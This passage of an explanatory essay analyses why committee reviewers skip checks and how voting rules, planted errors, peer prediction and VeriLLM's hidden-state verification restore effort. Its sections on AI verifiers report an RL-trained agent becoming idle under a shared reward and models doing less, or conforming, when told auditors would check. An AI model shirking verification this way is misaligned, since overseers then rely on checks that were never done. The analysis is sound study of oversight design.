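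Most of the variation in the reward then comes from the other members' votes. If the verifier is also right 70% of the time, a developer needs about 15 times as many examples to detect a given small improvement in its accuracy when it sits on a panel of seven as when it works alone, and about 44 times as many when it sits on a panel of thirteen.

A weak reward signal slows learning but doesn't itself teach a verifier to skip checks. If checking doesn't affect the reward, training has no average effect on how often the verifier checks. But a developer may penalise long reasoning to save computing, and that penalty acts like the cost c in the model. A larger panel reduces the reward for checking but leaves the penalty unchanged, so a verifier can learn to skip checks that its owner would want. If all members start out approving nearly everything, the pivot probability is close to zero, and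 training doesn't push any of them to start checking.

The calculation changes if the members are copies of one model, because each adjustment improves all of them. If their errors were independent, the signal on a panel of seven would be 7 × 0.185, or 1.3 times that of a sole verifier. A developer who trains the copies together would not have this free-riding problem. But the errors of copies are rarely independent, so the panel may be little better than one copy.

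*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of training methods for teams of AI agents, lists free-riding under shared rewards as an open problem. An agent that contributes almost nothing receives the same credit as its teammates.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied pairs of agents that solve maths problems in alternating turns, and observed one agent becoming idle during training. One agent planned and the other carried out the plan, and only the final answer earned a reward. The researchers measured each step's influence by blocking the model's access to it and recording how much the next step changed. After training, the agent carrying out the plan had much less influence than the planner, and it often left its steps blank or just summarised the plan. The pair's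 score on a standard set of maths problems fell from 75.0 before training to 74.4 after.

The two agents were the same model with different instructions, so one agent having its own interests can't explain the idleness. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of it to a formula that divides the credit for each turn by the total number of turns. If a two-turn solution and a four-turn solution both succeed, each turn of the shorter one receives twice the weight. Early in training, exchanges with an idle agent tended to be shorter, so the formula favoured idleness much as a penalty on effort would. Removing the division reduced the idleness but didn't eliminate it.

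This is good evidence that a shared reward doesn't stop team members from idling, but weak evidence about committees. The two agents produced one answer together and never voted, so their idleness can't have come from a low chance of casting the deciding vote.

### Telling a model that others will check

Free-riding wouldn't have to come from training if models made less effort when they expected others to check. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Shehata and Li asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to find an identification number by linking three facts scattered through a log. The prompt always included a wrong number as a preliminary guess. In some versions, they also told the model that one or more AI auditors would evaluate its answer and correct any errors.

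Three models each did the task with three kinds of background text. In eight of the nine combinations, mentioning one auditor changed accuracy by at most four percentage points. The large drops came when Shehata and Li mentioned two or more auditors and said they had all agreed on the wrong number. GPT-5.4's accuracy then fell from 100% to 23% on one kind of text. Gemini's fell to 59% at worst, and Claude's didn't fall.

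Conformity explains these drops better than free-riding does. The auditors acquired a wrong opinion at the same time as their number rose, and adding more of them didn't steadily worsen the results. GPT-5.4 scored 23% with two auditors and 37% with five. It also still cited many of the relevant facts in its written reasoning when its answer was wrong, so it had often done much of the work.

The ninth combination gives more reason to suspect free-riding. When the background text was a set of conversations, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98% to 25% after Shehata and Li mentioned a single auditor who had expressed no opinion. Accuracy could fall this way if the model left the work to the auditor. But the drop appeared in only one combination, and Shehata and Li measured accuracy and the content of the reasoning, so it may have had another cause.

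None of these experiments put AI verifiers on a majority committee and varied how many others they expected to check. A direct test would give the same model the same items, tell it that it is either the sole verifier or one of thirteen, and compare how many defects it finds and how much compute it uses. Repeating the test under a single-veto rule would separate free-riding from a general tendency to do less in a group, as it would for human reviewers.

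## Which committee size, voting rule and order of voting keep members checking?

A committee can keep its members checking without paying them if it is small, or if one proven defect is enough to block approval. Asking members one at a time also helps, as long as nobody knows who has already answered. In theory, a committee can also gain from a rule that sometimes ignores good evidence, although its members will be tempted to break that rule.

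### One checker or three

On a committee that pools its findings, as in the model of Koriyama and Szentes, everyone always checks only if the last member's check is worth its cost. In the defect model, a check costs 1 and the first is worth 4.5. A second check helps only with the tenth of defects that the first one misses, so it is worth 0.45. By this test, the largest committee on which everyone always checks has one member. (Under majority rule, committees of up to thirteen can sustain some checking.)

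More accurate checks can reduce the number of members who will check, because they leave less for later members to find. In an example from Gerardi and Yariv's *Information Acquisition in Committees* (2007), ten members all check when each is right 85% of the time, but only four do when each is right 95% of the time. The ten less accurate members reach very slightly better decisions than the four.

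A single named checker catches 90% of defects and uses 1 unit of effort per change. Three members under majority rule catch about 96% at their stable rate, but use 2.9 units in total. The higher catch rate saves each person affected by defects about 0.28 units per change, so the extra 1.9 units of effort are worthwhile only if defects affect at least seven people, as they do in most software. But the committee of three can also settle into approving everything unread, while a sole checker has no one to leave the work to.

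A sole decider may also get more help from the author. In *Optimally Dictatorial Committees*, a lobbyist who wants approval gives the sole decider enough evidence that she doesn't investigate for herself, as she would if he gave less. In code review, the author might supply thorough tests for the same reason. But the lobbyist has to publish whatever his investigation finds, whereas an author may be able to leave out a failing test. A sole checker who is incompetent or biased also has no colleagues to correct her.

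### When one objection blocks approval

Suppose one proven defect stops a change, however many members approve it. If all Ana's colleagues approve unread, her check is worth 4.5, the same as if she were deciding alone. So if a member deciding alone would check, it is no longer an equilibrium for everyone to approve unread.

On a committee of n, Ana's check matters only if none of the other n − 1 members finds the defect. If each of them scrutinises at rate r and finds a defect with probability s, this happens with probability (1 − rs)^(n − 1). In the symmetric equilibrium, a check is worth exactly what it costs:

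d × L × s × (1 − rs)^(n − 1) = c.

The committee misses a defect if all n members do, which has probability (1 − rs)^n. Solving the equation for 1 − rs and substituting gives a detection rate of

1 − [c/(dLs)]^(n/(n − 1)).

Here c/(dLs) is 1/4.5. The majority-rule figures in the table are for the stable rate of scrutiny, where there is one.

| Committee size n | Chance that a member checks | Average number of checks | Detection rate, one objection blocks | Detection rate, majority rule |
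|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59% | 1.76 | 90% | 96% |
| 7 | 25% | 1.72 | 83% | 82% |
| 13 | 13% | 1.70 | 80% | 57% |
| 15 | 11% | 1.70 | 80% | 0% |
| 101 | 1.7% | 1.68 | 78% | 0% |

The average number of checks per change stays nearly the same as the committee grows, but the number varies more from one change to the next. The share of changes that nobody checks rises from 7% on a committee of three to 16% on a committee of thirteen, so the detection rate falls, although it never drops below about 78%.

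Majority rule does better with three reviewers, if they don't all approve without checking, because two of them must find a defect to block the change, which gives each more reason to look. But two reviewers who can each block a change catch 95% of defects with 1.7 units of effort, while three under majority rule catch only slightly more with 2.9.

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. A group needs one volunteer, everyone benefits if somebody comes forward, and each person would rather it were someone else. In the symmetric equilibrium, the chance that nobody volunteers rises with the size of the group, towards the ratio of the volunteer's cost to the benefit. The ratio here is 1/4.5, or 22%, which is the share of defects that a very large committee misses. (The main difference is that Diekmann's volunteers always succeed, whereas a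 reviewer can look and find nothing.)

This decline leaves the members no worse off. On any committee of two or more, each member loses about 1.1 units per change, counting both effort and defects, because members of larger committees save in effort what they lose in defects. People who use the program but don't review it save no effort, so their expected loss rises from 0.25 units with two reviewers to 0.98 with thirteen.

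A chair can prevent the decline by naming one member to check. Her check is worth 4.5 when the others approve unread, while a second member's check would be worth only 0.45, so nobody has a reason to deviate. The committee then catches 90% of defects whatever its size. This would not work under majority rule, because the other members would outvote her.

### False alarms and unanimous juries

The defect model assumes that reviewers who check a change never raise a false alarm. Suppose instead that a reviewer wrongly reports a defect in 5% of the sound changes she checks. If any objection blocked a change, thirteen reviewers who checked everything would block 49% of sound changes, and they would still block about 8% if they checked at the 13% rate in the table. Under majority rule, thirteen reviewers who checked everything would block about one sound change in a million.

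Sound changes are also nineteen times as common as defective ones, so just over half of these objections would be wrong. A committee that uses the one-objection rule therefore needs someone to confirm each cited defect, which takes time only when somebody objects.

Some objections are matters of judgement that nobody can confirm. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) studied a similar problem in juries that must be unanimous to convict. They found that requiring unanimity can make a large jury more likely to convict an innocent defendant, according to the summary in *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (Kattwinkel and Winter, 2026).

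For example, suppose that conviction must be unanimous, each juror's evidence is right 70% of the time, guilt and innocence are equally likely, and the two possible errors are equally bad. If three jurors all voted on their own evidence, they would convict only 2.7% of innocent defendants. But a juror who leans towards innocence can change the verdict only if everyone else votes guilty, which suggests that she is wrong. In the symmetric equilibrium, she votes guilty anyway 31% of the time on a jury of three, which convicts 14% of innocent defendants, and 82% of the time on a jury of twelve, which convicts 21%. Thirteen jurors with equally good evidence, deciding by simple majority, would convict about 6%.

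A reviewer who thinks a design is fragile is in the same position as this juror. If everyone else has approved it, she may decide she is worrying about nothing. A reviewer who can make the program crash on demand has no such doubt, because the program crashes however many people approved it. Kattwinkel and Winter also cite Bouton and colleagues' argument that majority rule with a veto is better than unanimity when members sometimes have private reasons to oppose one of the options.

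Persico also accounts for members' incentive to gather information. He finds that requiring a large majority or unanimity to overturn the status quo can be optimal only if each member's information is accurate enough. This holds whatever the members want and however much effort the information takes. In an earlier version, *Consensus and the Accuracy of Signals*, Persico (2000) reports that the result also holds when members differ from each other.

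Koriyama and Szentes explain that under unanimity, a member's vote for a proposal matters only if everyone else supports it too. If six colleagues each recognise a good proposal 60% of the time, they all support it in 5% of cases, so the seventh has little reason to study it. If they each recognise it 95% of the time, they all support it in 74% of cases.

The one-objection rule is also a unanimity rule, since approval requires that nobody objects. It avoids Persico's difficulty in the defect model because nobody ever objects to a sound change. This holds even if checks miss many defects, as long as they never flag a defect that isn't there. The difficulty returns if reviewers raise false alarms that nobody can rule out.

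*Deliberating Collective Decisions* models a committee that keeps gathering evidence until enough members agree. In the model, rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions. Impatient members do more harm under majority rule than under these stricter rules.

### Asking members one at a time

In the symmetric model, a chair could replace a three-member committee's vote by asking members in random order to check and report privately, calling on the third only if the first two disagree. The result is the same as if all three had checked and voted. If each check is right 70% of the time and a correct decision is worth 100 points to each member, the committee is right 78.4% of the time with either method, but asking in turn takes an average of 2.42 checks instead of three.

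The chair's method also gives members more reason to check, because it skips the third member whenever the first two have settled the matter. When all three vote at once, a check is worth 20 × 0.42, or 8.4 points. Suppose instead that the chair asks Ana without telling her how many others have already reported. Ana has a 41% chance of being first, a 41% chance of being second and a 17% chance of being third. Her report decides the result 42% of the time in the first two positions and always in the third. On average it decides the result 52% of the time, so her check is worth 10.4 points.

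It is essential that members don't know their place in the voting order. If Ana loses 9 points by checking and knows she votes first, the check is worth only 8.4 points to her, so she guesses. If she doesn't know her place, she has to consider that her colleagues may already have disagreed, leaving the decision to her.

*Optimal voting schemes with costly information acquisition* (Gershkov and Szentes, 2009) proves that a group whose members all want the same thing does best when a chair asks them for reports in random order, without telling them their position or what the others reported. Among methods that always follow the evidence, the best one has the chair stop once she is confident enough, and the confidence required falls with each report. In the example, one report gives 70% confidence and the chair continues. Two matching reports give 84%, so she stops. If three reports split two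 to one, her confidence is back at 70%, but that is now enough for her to stop.

Shen (2025), in *Sequential Solicitation of Costly Information*, reaches a similar conclusion about a client who consults several advisers and hires one to carry out his own recommendation. Asking them one at a time, without telling them what has happened so far, can keep them investigating at costs that would deter them if they were all asked at once. If the advisers think the client trusts her own hunch too much, they may tell her what she wants to hear. Shen finds that having enough advisers solves this problem.

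Open voting in sequence can have the opposite effect, because later members see the earlier votes. Suppose again that a member loses 9 points by checking, and that the first member has checked and voted to approve. If the second member copies that vote, the committee is right 70% of the time. If she checks instead, and the third member breaks any tie, it is right 78.4% of the time. That gain is worth only 8.4 points to her, so she copies the vote, and the committee reaches a majority after one check.

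When information is free, later voters need not copy earlier ones. Dekel and Piccione (2000) proved in *Sequential Voting Procedures* that, under standard conditions, any symmetric equilibrium of a simultaneous vote is also an equilibrium of a sequential one. Intuitively, a voter who considers only the cases where her vote is decisive already takes a particular split of the other votes as given. But *Sequential Voting with Abstention* shows that if voters can abstain, even a tiny cost of voting generally makes the two sets of equilibria different. In the example of the second reviewer, the cost of checking makes copying worthwhile.

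Asking people in turn takes longer than asking them all at once, and the secrecy is hard to maintain. Many code-review tools show each approval as it arrives, and a member who gets a request a week after the change appeared can guess that she isn't first. The method also does little when defects are rare. In the defect model, a chair who asks a second member to check unless the first has found a defect would have to ask for that second check on about 95.5% of changes, so the second member would learn almost nothing from being asked. A check would be worth 0.46 to each member instead of 0.45, still well below its cost.

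### Rules that sometimes ignore good evidence

A group can also get its members to gather more evidence by committing to a rule that makes imperfect use of it. Li (2001), in *A Theory of Conservatism*, proposes a "conservative" rule, which decides against the option the group favours unless the evidence for it is strong. Li and Suen (2009), in *Decision-making in Committees*, explain that a group leaning heavily towards approval will approve on most evidence, so gathering more seldom changes its decision. If the group demands stronger evidence before approving, each member's contribution matters more.

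To see the size of the effect, suppose that 80% of changes are sound and that each of five members loses 100 units whenever the committee makes either kind of error. The committee combines its members' evidence into a score, which averages 1 for sound changes and 0 for defective ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. The best rule is to approve any change that scores above 0.15. Each member then loses an average of 11.2 units per change to errors.

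Raising the cut-off to 0.25 would increase each member's loss from errors to 11.5 units if the evidence stayed the same. But it also makes a little more precision worth 25% more to each member. If the effort needed for each further unit of precision rises in proportion to how much a member has already gathered, the committee gathers about 10% more precision, and each member loses 10.7 units to errors. That saving outweighs the additional effort.

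A small amount of conservatism always helps in this model, because a slight increase near the best cut-off barely affects the errors but immediately gives members more reason to gather evidence. Li and Suen add that larger committees should be more conservative because their members free-ride more, and that too much conservatism weakens the incentive to gather evidence.

In Li's model, members can see each other's evidence. Gerardi and Yariv find that a distorted rule can still help when members gather evidence privately and could lie about it. Suppose that half of all changes are defective, and that each member loses 70 units if the committee accepts a defective change, 30 if it rejects a sound one, and 2 for checking. Each check is right 85% of the time. Two members will both check under the best rule for two, which accepts a change only if both favour it. Each then loses 4.95 units to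 errors on average. With a third member, the best rule accepts a change if at least two favour it, but each member's check then saves that member only 1.91 units, slightly less than the 2 lost by checking.

Suppose the committee of three rejects 2% of the changes that exactly two members favour. A member who skips the check would do best to vote against every change. When both colleagues are in favour, that vote now exposes a change that is very probably sound to a 2% chance of rejection, whereas the original rule would have passed it. This raises the value of a check to 2.06, so all three members check, and each person's loss from errors falls from 4.95 units to 3.1. Gerardi and Yariv prove that when checking takes little enough effort, some distorted rule beats every rule that follows the evidence, if there are more potential members than the rules that follow the evidence can keep checking.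 When checking takes more effort, a distorted rule may not help.

Kattwinkel and Winter find a different reason for members to ignore good evidence. In their model, information is free, but members favor one option more than the rule's designer does. The best rule can then be to choose that option only if neither too few nor too many members vote for it. The risk of defeating the option with too many votes deters members from supporting it against their own evidence. Kattwinkel and Winter compare this to a Talmudic rule that acquitted a defendant in a capital case if the judges unanimously found him guilty.

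All these rules are hard to keep to because they require a group to make decisions it knows are wrong given its evidence. In the conservative example, once the five members have gathered their extra evidence, the best cut-off is about 0.18. Switching to it would reduce each member's expected loss from 10.7 to 10.5, so everyone would want to switch. But if members expect to switch, they gather less evidence to begin with, and the loss goes back to 11.2.

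Koriyama and Szentes think many committees can't make such commitments, so they study only committees that follow the evidence. Li and Suen describe a stronger threat, deciding against the evidence whenever a member hasn't done enough work. This could in principle induce the ideal amount of effort, but the committee would have to monitor each member's effort, which they consider unrealistic. A fixed cut-off is easier to enforce, for instance with software that blocks any change below it. Randomly rejecting 2% of narrowly approved changes would be harder to defend, especially to the author of a change that two of three reviewers had checked and supported.

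## Can payments and planted errors make verifiers check?

Payments can make verifiers check, but only if a verifier who skips the check earns less. A common scheme pays a bonus for voting with the majority, but if all members approve everything unread, they can all earn the bonus on every item. Planted errors can make skipping earn less on a committee of any size, as long as members can't tell them from ordinary work.

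### Paying members to vote with the majority

Kleros, an online service that settles disputes, picks anonymous jurors at random and pays those who vote with the majority. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach write in *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2023) that it had allegedly settled more than a thousand disputes, but that doesn't show how many it settled correctly.

In the defect model, one change in twenty is defective, and scrutiny costs 1 and finds 90% of defects. Suppose the committee's seven members are now hired reviewers who lose nothing if a defect gets through, and each earns a bonus of 30 for voting with the majority. The table gives Ana's average earnings per change, after the cost of scrutiny.

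| What Ana's six colleagues do | Ana approves unread | Ana scrutinises and votes on what she finds |
|---|---|---|
| All approve unread | 30.00 | 27.65 |
| All scrutinise | 28.52 | 28.85 |

If Ana's colleagues approve everything, rejecting a defective change puts her in the minority. She does the work of checking and then loses her bonus even though she is right. If she found the defects but approved the changes anyway, she would still earn only 29. If her colleagues scrutinise the changes, they reject nearly every defective one, and she has to scrutinise too to vote with them. Both patterns are equilibria, and the reviewers earn more when nobody reads the changes.

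Neither a larger nor a smaller bonus helps. At a bonus of 300, Ana loses 14.50 per change by being the only one to scrutinise, compared with 2.35 at a bonus of 30. Below about 23, she should approve unread even if everyone else scrutinises.

CountChain, the network that counts advertising views, has the same problem in reverse, since only a "True" vote needs proof there. When most verifiers vote "True", those who agreed gain a point, and those who voted "False" lose a point and their deposit. When most vote "False", nobody gains or loses points. Nassirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that everyone voting "False" without looking is an equilibrium. They also prove that if all the others check honestly, a verifier should do the same exactly when

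2p > c,

where p is the share of claims that are true and c is the cost of a search, measured in points. The 2 is there because a search turns the loss of a point into a gain of one.

CountChain's verifiers have a reason to prefer the honest equilibrium if searching takes little effort, because a committee that always votes "False" earns nothing. A software project could copy this by paying reviewers only when they join a majority that rejects a change. Reviewers who all approved everything would then earn nothing, but one who started checking alone would still be 1 unit worse off.

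Nassirzadeh and colleagues also ran simulations in which 14 verifiers, each right 85% of the time, accepted 982 of 1,000 true claims. Because the researchers chose the 85% themselves, the simulations test how well votes combine but not whether the points would induce anyone to search.

### When jurors find the truth

In the model of Caragiannis and Schwartzbach, jurors care only about money. Each juror decides how much effort to make, then votes either for the answer the evidence seems to favour or for the opposite one. A juror's payment depends only on how many others voted the same way.

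Every payment rule of this kind has an equilibrium in which nobody makes any effort. The votes are then coin tosses, so both answers pay the same on average and jurors earn nothing extra by knowing the truth. Every equilibrium also has a mirror image in which jurors make the same effort but vote the opposite way. A jury that is right 90% of the time in one equilibrium is wrong 90% of the time in its mirror image, and everyone earns the same in both.

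Caragiannis and Schwartzbach simulated 100 jurors over 50 rounds. More effort brought the well-informed jurors closer to the truth and took the rest, who were misinformed, further from it. With a flat bonus w for joining the majority, a juror who is sure which side will win makes an effort only if w is above 2. A well-informed juror is then right with probability 1 − 1/w, which is 67% at a bonus of 3 and 80% at a bonus of 5.

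In the simulations, verdicts were mostly random up to a bonus of about 2.5. Above that, the jury usually found the truth if enough jurors were well informed, and usually reached the wrong answer if too few were. At a bonus of 3, however, verdicts stayed mostly random if jurors put little effort into the first round.

Paying as little as possible was also risky. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach calculated the cheapest payments that would make it an equilibrium for an average of 75% of jurors to vote correctly. But with about half the jurors well informed, effort fell towards zero over the rounds. The payments were almost the same for a narrow win and a narrow loss, so jurors in a close vote had little reason to work, which made the next vote close too.

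These simulations probably overstate how well committees that approve by default would perform. In this model, a juror who makes no effort tosses a coin, so the jurors can't all approve by default. To choose a bonus, a real committee would also have to know how quickly its members' accuracy improves with effort.

### What a fixed budget can buy

A fixed budget eventually becomes nearly worthless as it is spread over more people. Beccuti and Schneider (2026) prove this in *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* for paid representatives who vote on proposals for a blockchain such as Cardano and have no stake in the outcome. Raising a representative's accuracy from 1/2 to 1/2 + x costs her a × x, and the whole committee shares a budget B.

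Nobody takes part at a loss, so the committee's total spending on effort can't exceed B. If all n members make the same effort, x is at most B/(a × n). When every member improves by x, the committee's accuracy rises by at most n × x times the pivot probability among coin-tossers. The n cancels. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the committee is therefore right with probability at most

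1/2 + (B/a) × (pivot probability among coin-tossers),

or 1 if that is smaller. The last factor shrinks with the square root of the committee's size. If B is 1.2 and a is 1, the limit is 95% for a committee of five, 77% for thirteen and 60% for 101. No payment rule can beat it, but unequal effort can. Perfect accuracy costs 0.5 per person here, so the same budget would cover the costs of two perfectly informed members.

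When one answer is more likely from the start, the committee's maximum accuracy is closer to what it would get by always choosing that answer. If 95% of proposals are good, accepting everything is right 95% of the time, and 101 equally diligent members with this budget can be right at most 96% of the time.

Paying for votes is also difficult when nearly all changes are sound. Suppose 95% of changes are sound, and each of Ana's colleagues makes a check that is right 80% of the time. Even when a colleague's check suggests a defect, the change is still 83% likely to be sound, so colleagues who vote for what they believe approve everything. Ana's own check is right 99% of the time, so she should reject when it suggests a defect. But her colleagues' votes don't depend on the truth, so approving and rejecting each earn her a fixed amount, whatever she found. If the amounts differ, she maximizes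 her pay by casting the same vote every time. If they are equal, her pay is the same whether or not she votes honestly. Beccuti and Schneider prove that no payment rule based on votes and effort avoids this problem.

One proposal is to share the budget among the members of the winning side in proportion to effort, but only if that side includes more than half of the committee's members. Representatives who work harder attract more delegated votes, so without the second condition, one member of a committee of five could win alone with 60% of the votes and keep the whole budget. With it, she would get nothing unless at least two others joined her.

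Beccuti and Schneider compare this rule with one that shares the budget by effort alone. With three representatives and the same budget of 1.2, the new rule has an equilibrium in which the committee is right 91.2% of the time, compared with 86.2% under the effort-only rule. But the representatives work harder for the same pay, so each one's payoff after subtracting effort is 0.083 instead of 0.133.

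The rule also has equilibria in which everyone accepts, or everyone rejects, whatever they have learned. A lone dissenter earns nothing, so nobody dissents. The representatives still make an effort, since it earns them a larger share, but they ignore the results when they vote. In the example each of them keeps 0.133, more than in the accurate equilibrium, although the committee is right only half the time. Beccuti and Schneider warn that their proofs show which equilibria exist but don't predict which one people will reach. The proofs also assume that harder-working representatives receive more delegated votes, which requires the public to recognise who works hard.

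### Rewarding unanimity

A committee can also pay all its members the same amount, based on the margin of the vote. Nobody then needs to know how each member voted, whereas a juror's payment from Kleros can reveal her vote. *Appointed learning for the common good* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, 2022) studies such payments, funded by the rest of the population, in Martinelli's model, where members choose how much to learn.

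Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to each person, and raising one's accuracy to 1/2 + x costs 2x² + 3x³. Someone deciding alone would stop learning at 68% accuracy. Now suppose each member of a committee receives a bonus if the vote is unanimous. If all the others are certain of the right answer, a member can't change the decision, but a wrong vote would forfeit her bonus. She should therefore become certain too, provided the bonus is at least the marginal cost of accuracy at 100%, which is 4.25 here.

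On a committee of five, a bonus of 4.25 also allows a worse equilibrium, in which each member is right only about 74% of the time. Doubling the bonus removes it. On a committee of three, a bonus of 4.25 makes full certainty the only symmetric equilibrium. Three is also the cheapest size, because each additional member adds the cost of learning what the others already know. In a population of 1,001, the bonuses for three members would cost each of the other 998 people about 0.013.

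These calculations assume that members vote as their evidence suggests, and that those without evidence effectively toss a coin. Gersbach and colleagues use this assumption to rule out the equilibrium in which nobody learns anything and all vote the same way, which they consider implausible. They argue that anonymous members would struggle to collude. But reviewers who approve by default don't need to collude, and a bonus for unanimity would pay them in full for approving everything unread.

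### Planted errors

All these payments depend on how other people vote. A chair who hides known defects among the items can instead pay each member according to what that member finds. Suppose a share f of items carries a planted defect, scrutiny finds it with probability s, and a member who reports it earns R. Scrutiny then earns her f × s × R on average, so it pays for itself when

f × s × R ≥ c.

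The condition doesn't include the pivot probability, because the verifier earns R even if everyone else approves the item, so it is the same for a committee of three or 101. If f is 0.05, s is 0.9 and c is 1, R must be at least 22.2. Above that, scrutiny is strictly dominant, and universal approval is no longer an equilibrium.

With R set at 30, a member who checks everything earns an average of 1.35 per item. The majority bonus in the earlier table was also 30, but members collected it on almost every change and could do so without reading. A large committee is still expensive with planted errors, because thirteen members who each check every item need at least 13 units per item in total, compared with one for a single checker.

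The reward must be larger if planted errors are rarer, about 111 if one item in a hundred contains one. More frequent planted errors waste more of the reviewers' time on fake work. Several conditions have to hold whatever the rate.

Above all, plants must look like ordinary items until someone does the full check. If members can spot half of them at a glance, they collect those rewards without reading properly, and only the other half gives them a reason to do the full check, so R has to be at least 44. Plants also have to resemble the defects that matter, because reviewers who learn that most plants are misspelt variable names will look for those instead.

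The reward R must be large enough to make reading long items worthwhile, as well as short ones. If a long change takes 3 units of effort to read, a member should skip it unless R for changes of that length is at least 67. The scheme also needs a citation rule. Without one, a member could report every item without reading it and collect R for each planted error.

Members can defeat the scheme by sharing what they find. If one of thirteen reviewers checks an item and tells the rest, all thirteen can claim the reward for a total of 1 unit of effort. Giving each member a copy with a different planted defect would prevent this, but the copies would take more work to prepare. The person who plants the defects must also keep them secret and remove them before the software reaches users.

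The condition assumes that people respond to any gain, however small. But the students in Pittsburgh often ignored small gains and losses when deciding whether to buy a check, so a sensible R would be well above 22.

*It Takes Two* describes planted items, which it calls "flags", as a remedy for the verifier's dilemma, because they keep verifiers alert even when nobody cheats. It notes that flags work well against laziness if the expected reward covers the cost of verification. But verifiers may also lie, and a network without a trusted party has nobody to judge their reports.

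### Peer prediction

Peer prediction pays a verifier based on how her report compares with another verifier's, and doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. A flat payment for matching would again reward universal approval, so the payment has to depend on how surprising the match is.

For example, suppose one item in twenty has a defect, a check costs 1 and always finds any defect, and Ana and Ben report separately. Ana receives the following amounts.

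| | Ben reports a defect | Ben reports no defect |
|---|---|---|
| Ana reports a defect | 40 | −3 |
| Ana reports no defect | −40 | 2 |

If Ben checks honestly, Ana earns an average of 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 2 = 3.9 per item by doing the same, or 2.9 after the cost of the check. If she always reports "no defect" without checking, she loses 0.1 per item on average. If she always reports a defect, she loses 0.85. Guessing at random also loses money, since it mixes those two strategies.

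These amounts depend on how common defects are. If only one item in a thousand had a defect, the penalty for missing what Ben found would have to rise from 40 to about 2,000 to keep lazy approval unprofitable. *It Takes Two* therefore combines peer prediction with flags, which keep unusual items common enough for moderate payments to work. It proves that, under broad conditions, payments can be set so that a verifier profits from checking and reporting honestly but can't expect to profit without checking.

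The proof assumes that all the other verifiers are honest. In the example, if Ben always reports "no defect", Ana earns 2 by copying him and only 0.75 by checking, so universal approval remains an equilibrium. It pays less than the 2.9 each would earn if both checked, which is an improvement on the majority bonus. But if Ben checked and privately told Ana the answer, she would earn 3.9 without doing any work.

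*It Takes Two* also proves that its payments can withstand some collusion. They can withstand more when honesty pays much better than dishonesty and the payments themselves are small. The paper also calculates a table of payments for one method of verifying AI training, but these results don't show whether human verifiers would understand such a table well enough to respond to it.

### Requiring evidence of the work

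A network can pay only those who can show that they did the computation, instead of paying for the right vote. *VeriLLM* does this for networks in which strangers run language models for each other. As a model produces text, it calculates long lists of intermediate numbers called hidden states. The provider records these, and verifiers have to reproduce them.

The process has several steps:

1. A verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through its part of the model. It can process all the words at once, so this takes much less computing than writing the answer did, about 1% by *VeriLLM*'s estimate.
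2. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its hidden states, which it can't alter afterwards.
3. It compares its hidden states with the provider's and submits a sealed verdict.
4. A random draw that nobody can predict selects a few positions in the hidden states. The verifier reveals its verdict and its numbers at those positions.
5. A program on the blockchain checks the numbers and fines verifiers whose numbers don't fit.

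A verifier who approves without computing anything has no numbers to reveal, however the others vote. If each sampled position has a 10% chance of exposing invented numbers, sampling 44 positions exposes them 99% of the time. Sealing the verdicts also stops a verifier from copying the others' published answers.

The comparison has to allow for small differences between computers. In a test reported in *VeriLLM*, the same model ran on two kinds of hardware, and 1,240 of 3,584 numbers matched exactly. When the provider secretly used a compressed version of the model, only 29 matched. In a prototype with ten machines, verification took about 3.5% of the 1.37 seconds per request. These tests show the comparison is feasible and fast, but they did not include strangers trying to make money by cheating.

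Private copying is harder to stop than public copying. If one operator runs several verifiers, it can do the computation once and submit the result for all of them. A provider can also send its hidden states to friendly verifiers in advance to submit as their own. *VeriLLM* has two defences against collusion. Verifiers of the model's last part must check that their numbers lead to the words the provider published, and any honest verifier can submit a cryptographic proof that the computation was wrong. However, *VeriLLM* elsewhere dismisses such proofs as impractical for large models.

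If a committee rejects an answer, the provider can ask a larger committee to review it, and verifiers who wrongly rejected it then pay a fine. This protects honest providers from dishonest committees, which can form even when most verifiers in the network are honest. For example, if 40 of 100 verifiers are dishonest, they hold a majority on 35% of randomly chosen committees of three. But if a dishonest committee accepts a cheating provider's answer, the provider has no reason to ask for a review. *VeriLLM* claims that honest voting is the only equilibrium, but it assumes that most verifiers in the network are honest.

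This approach also requires work that leaves evidence. An Apache tester could publish output that only someone who had compiled the release would have. This would show that a computer had compiled the code, but not that anyone had read it.
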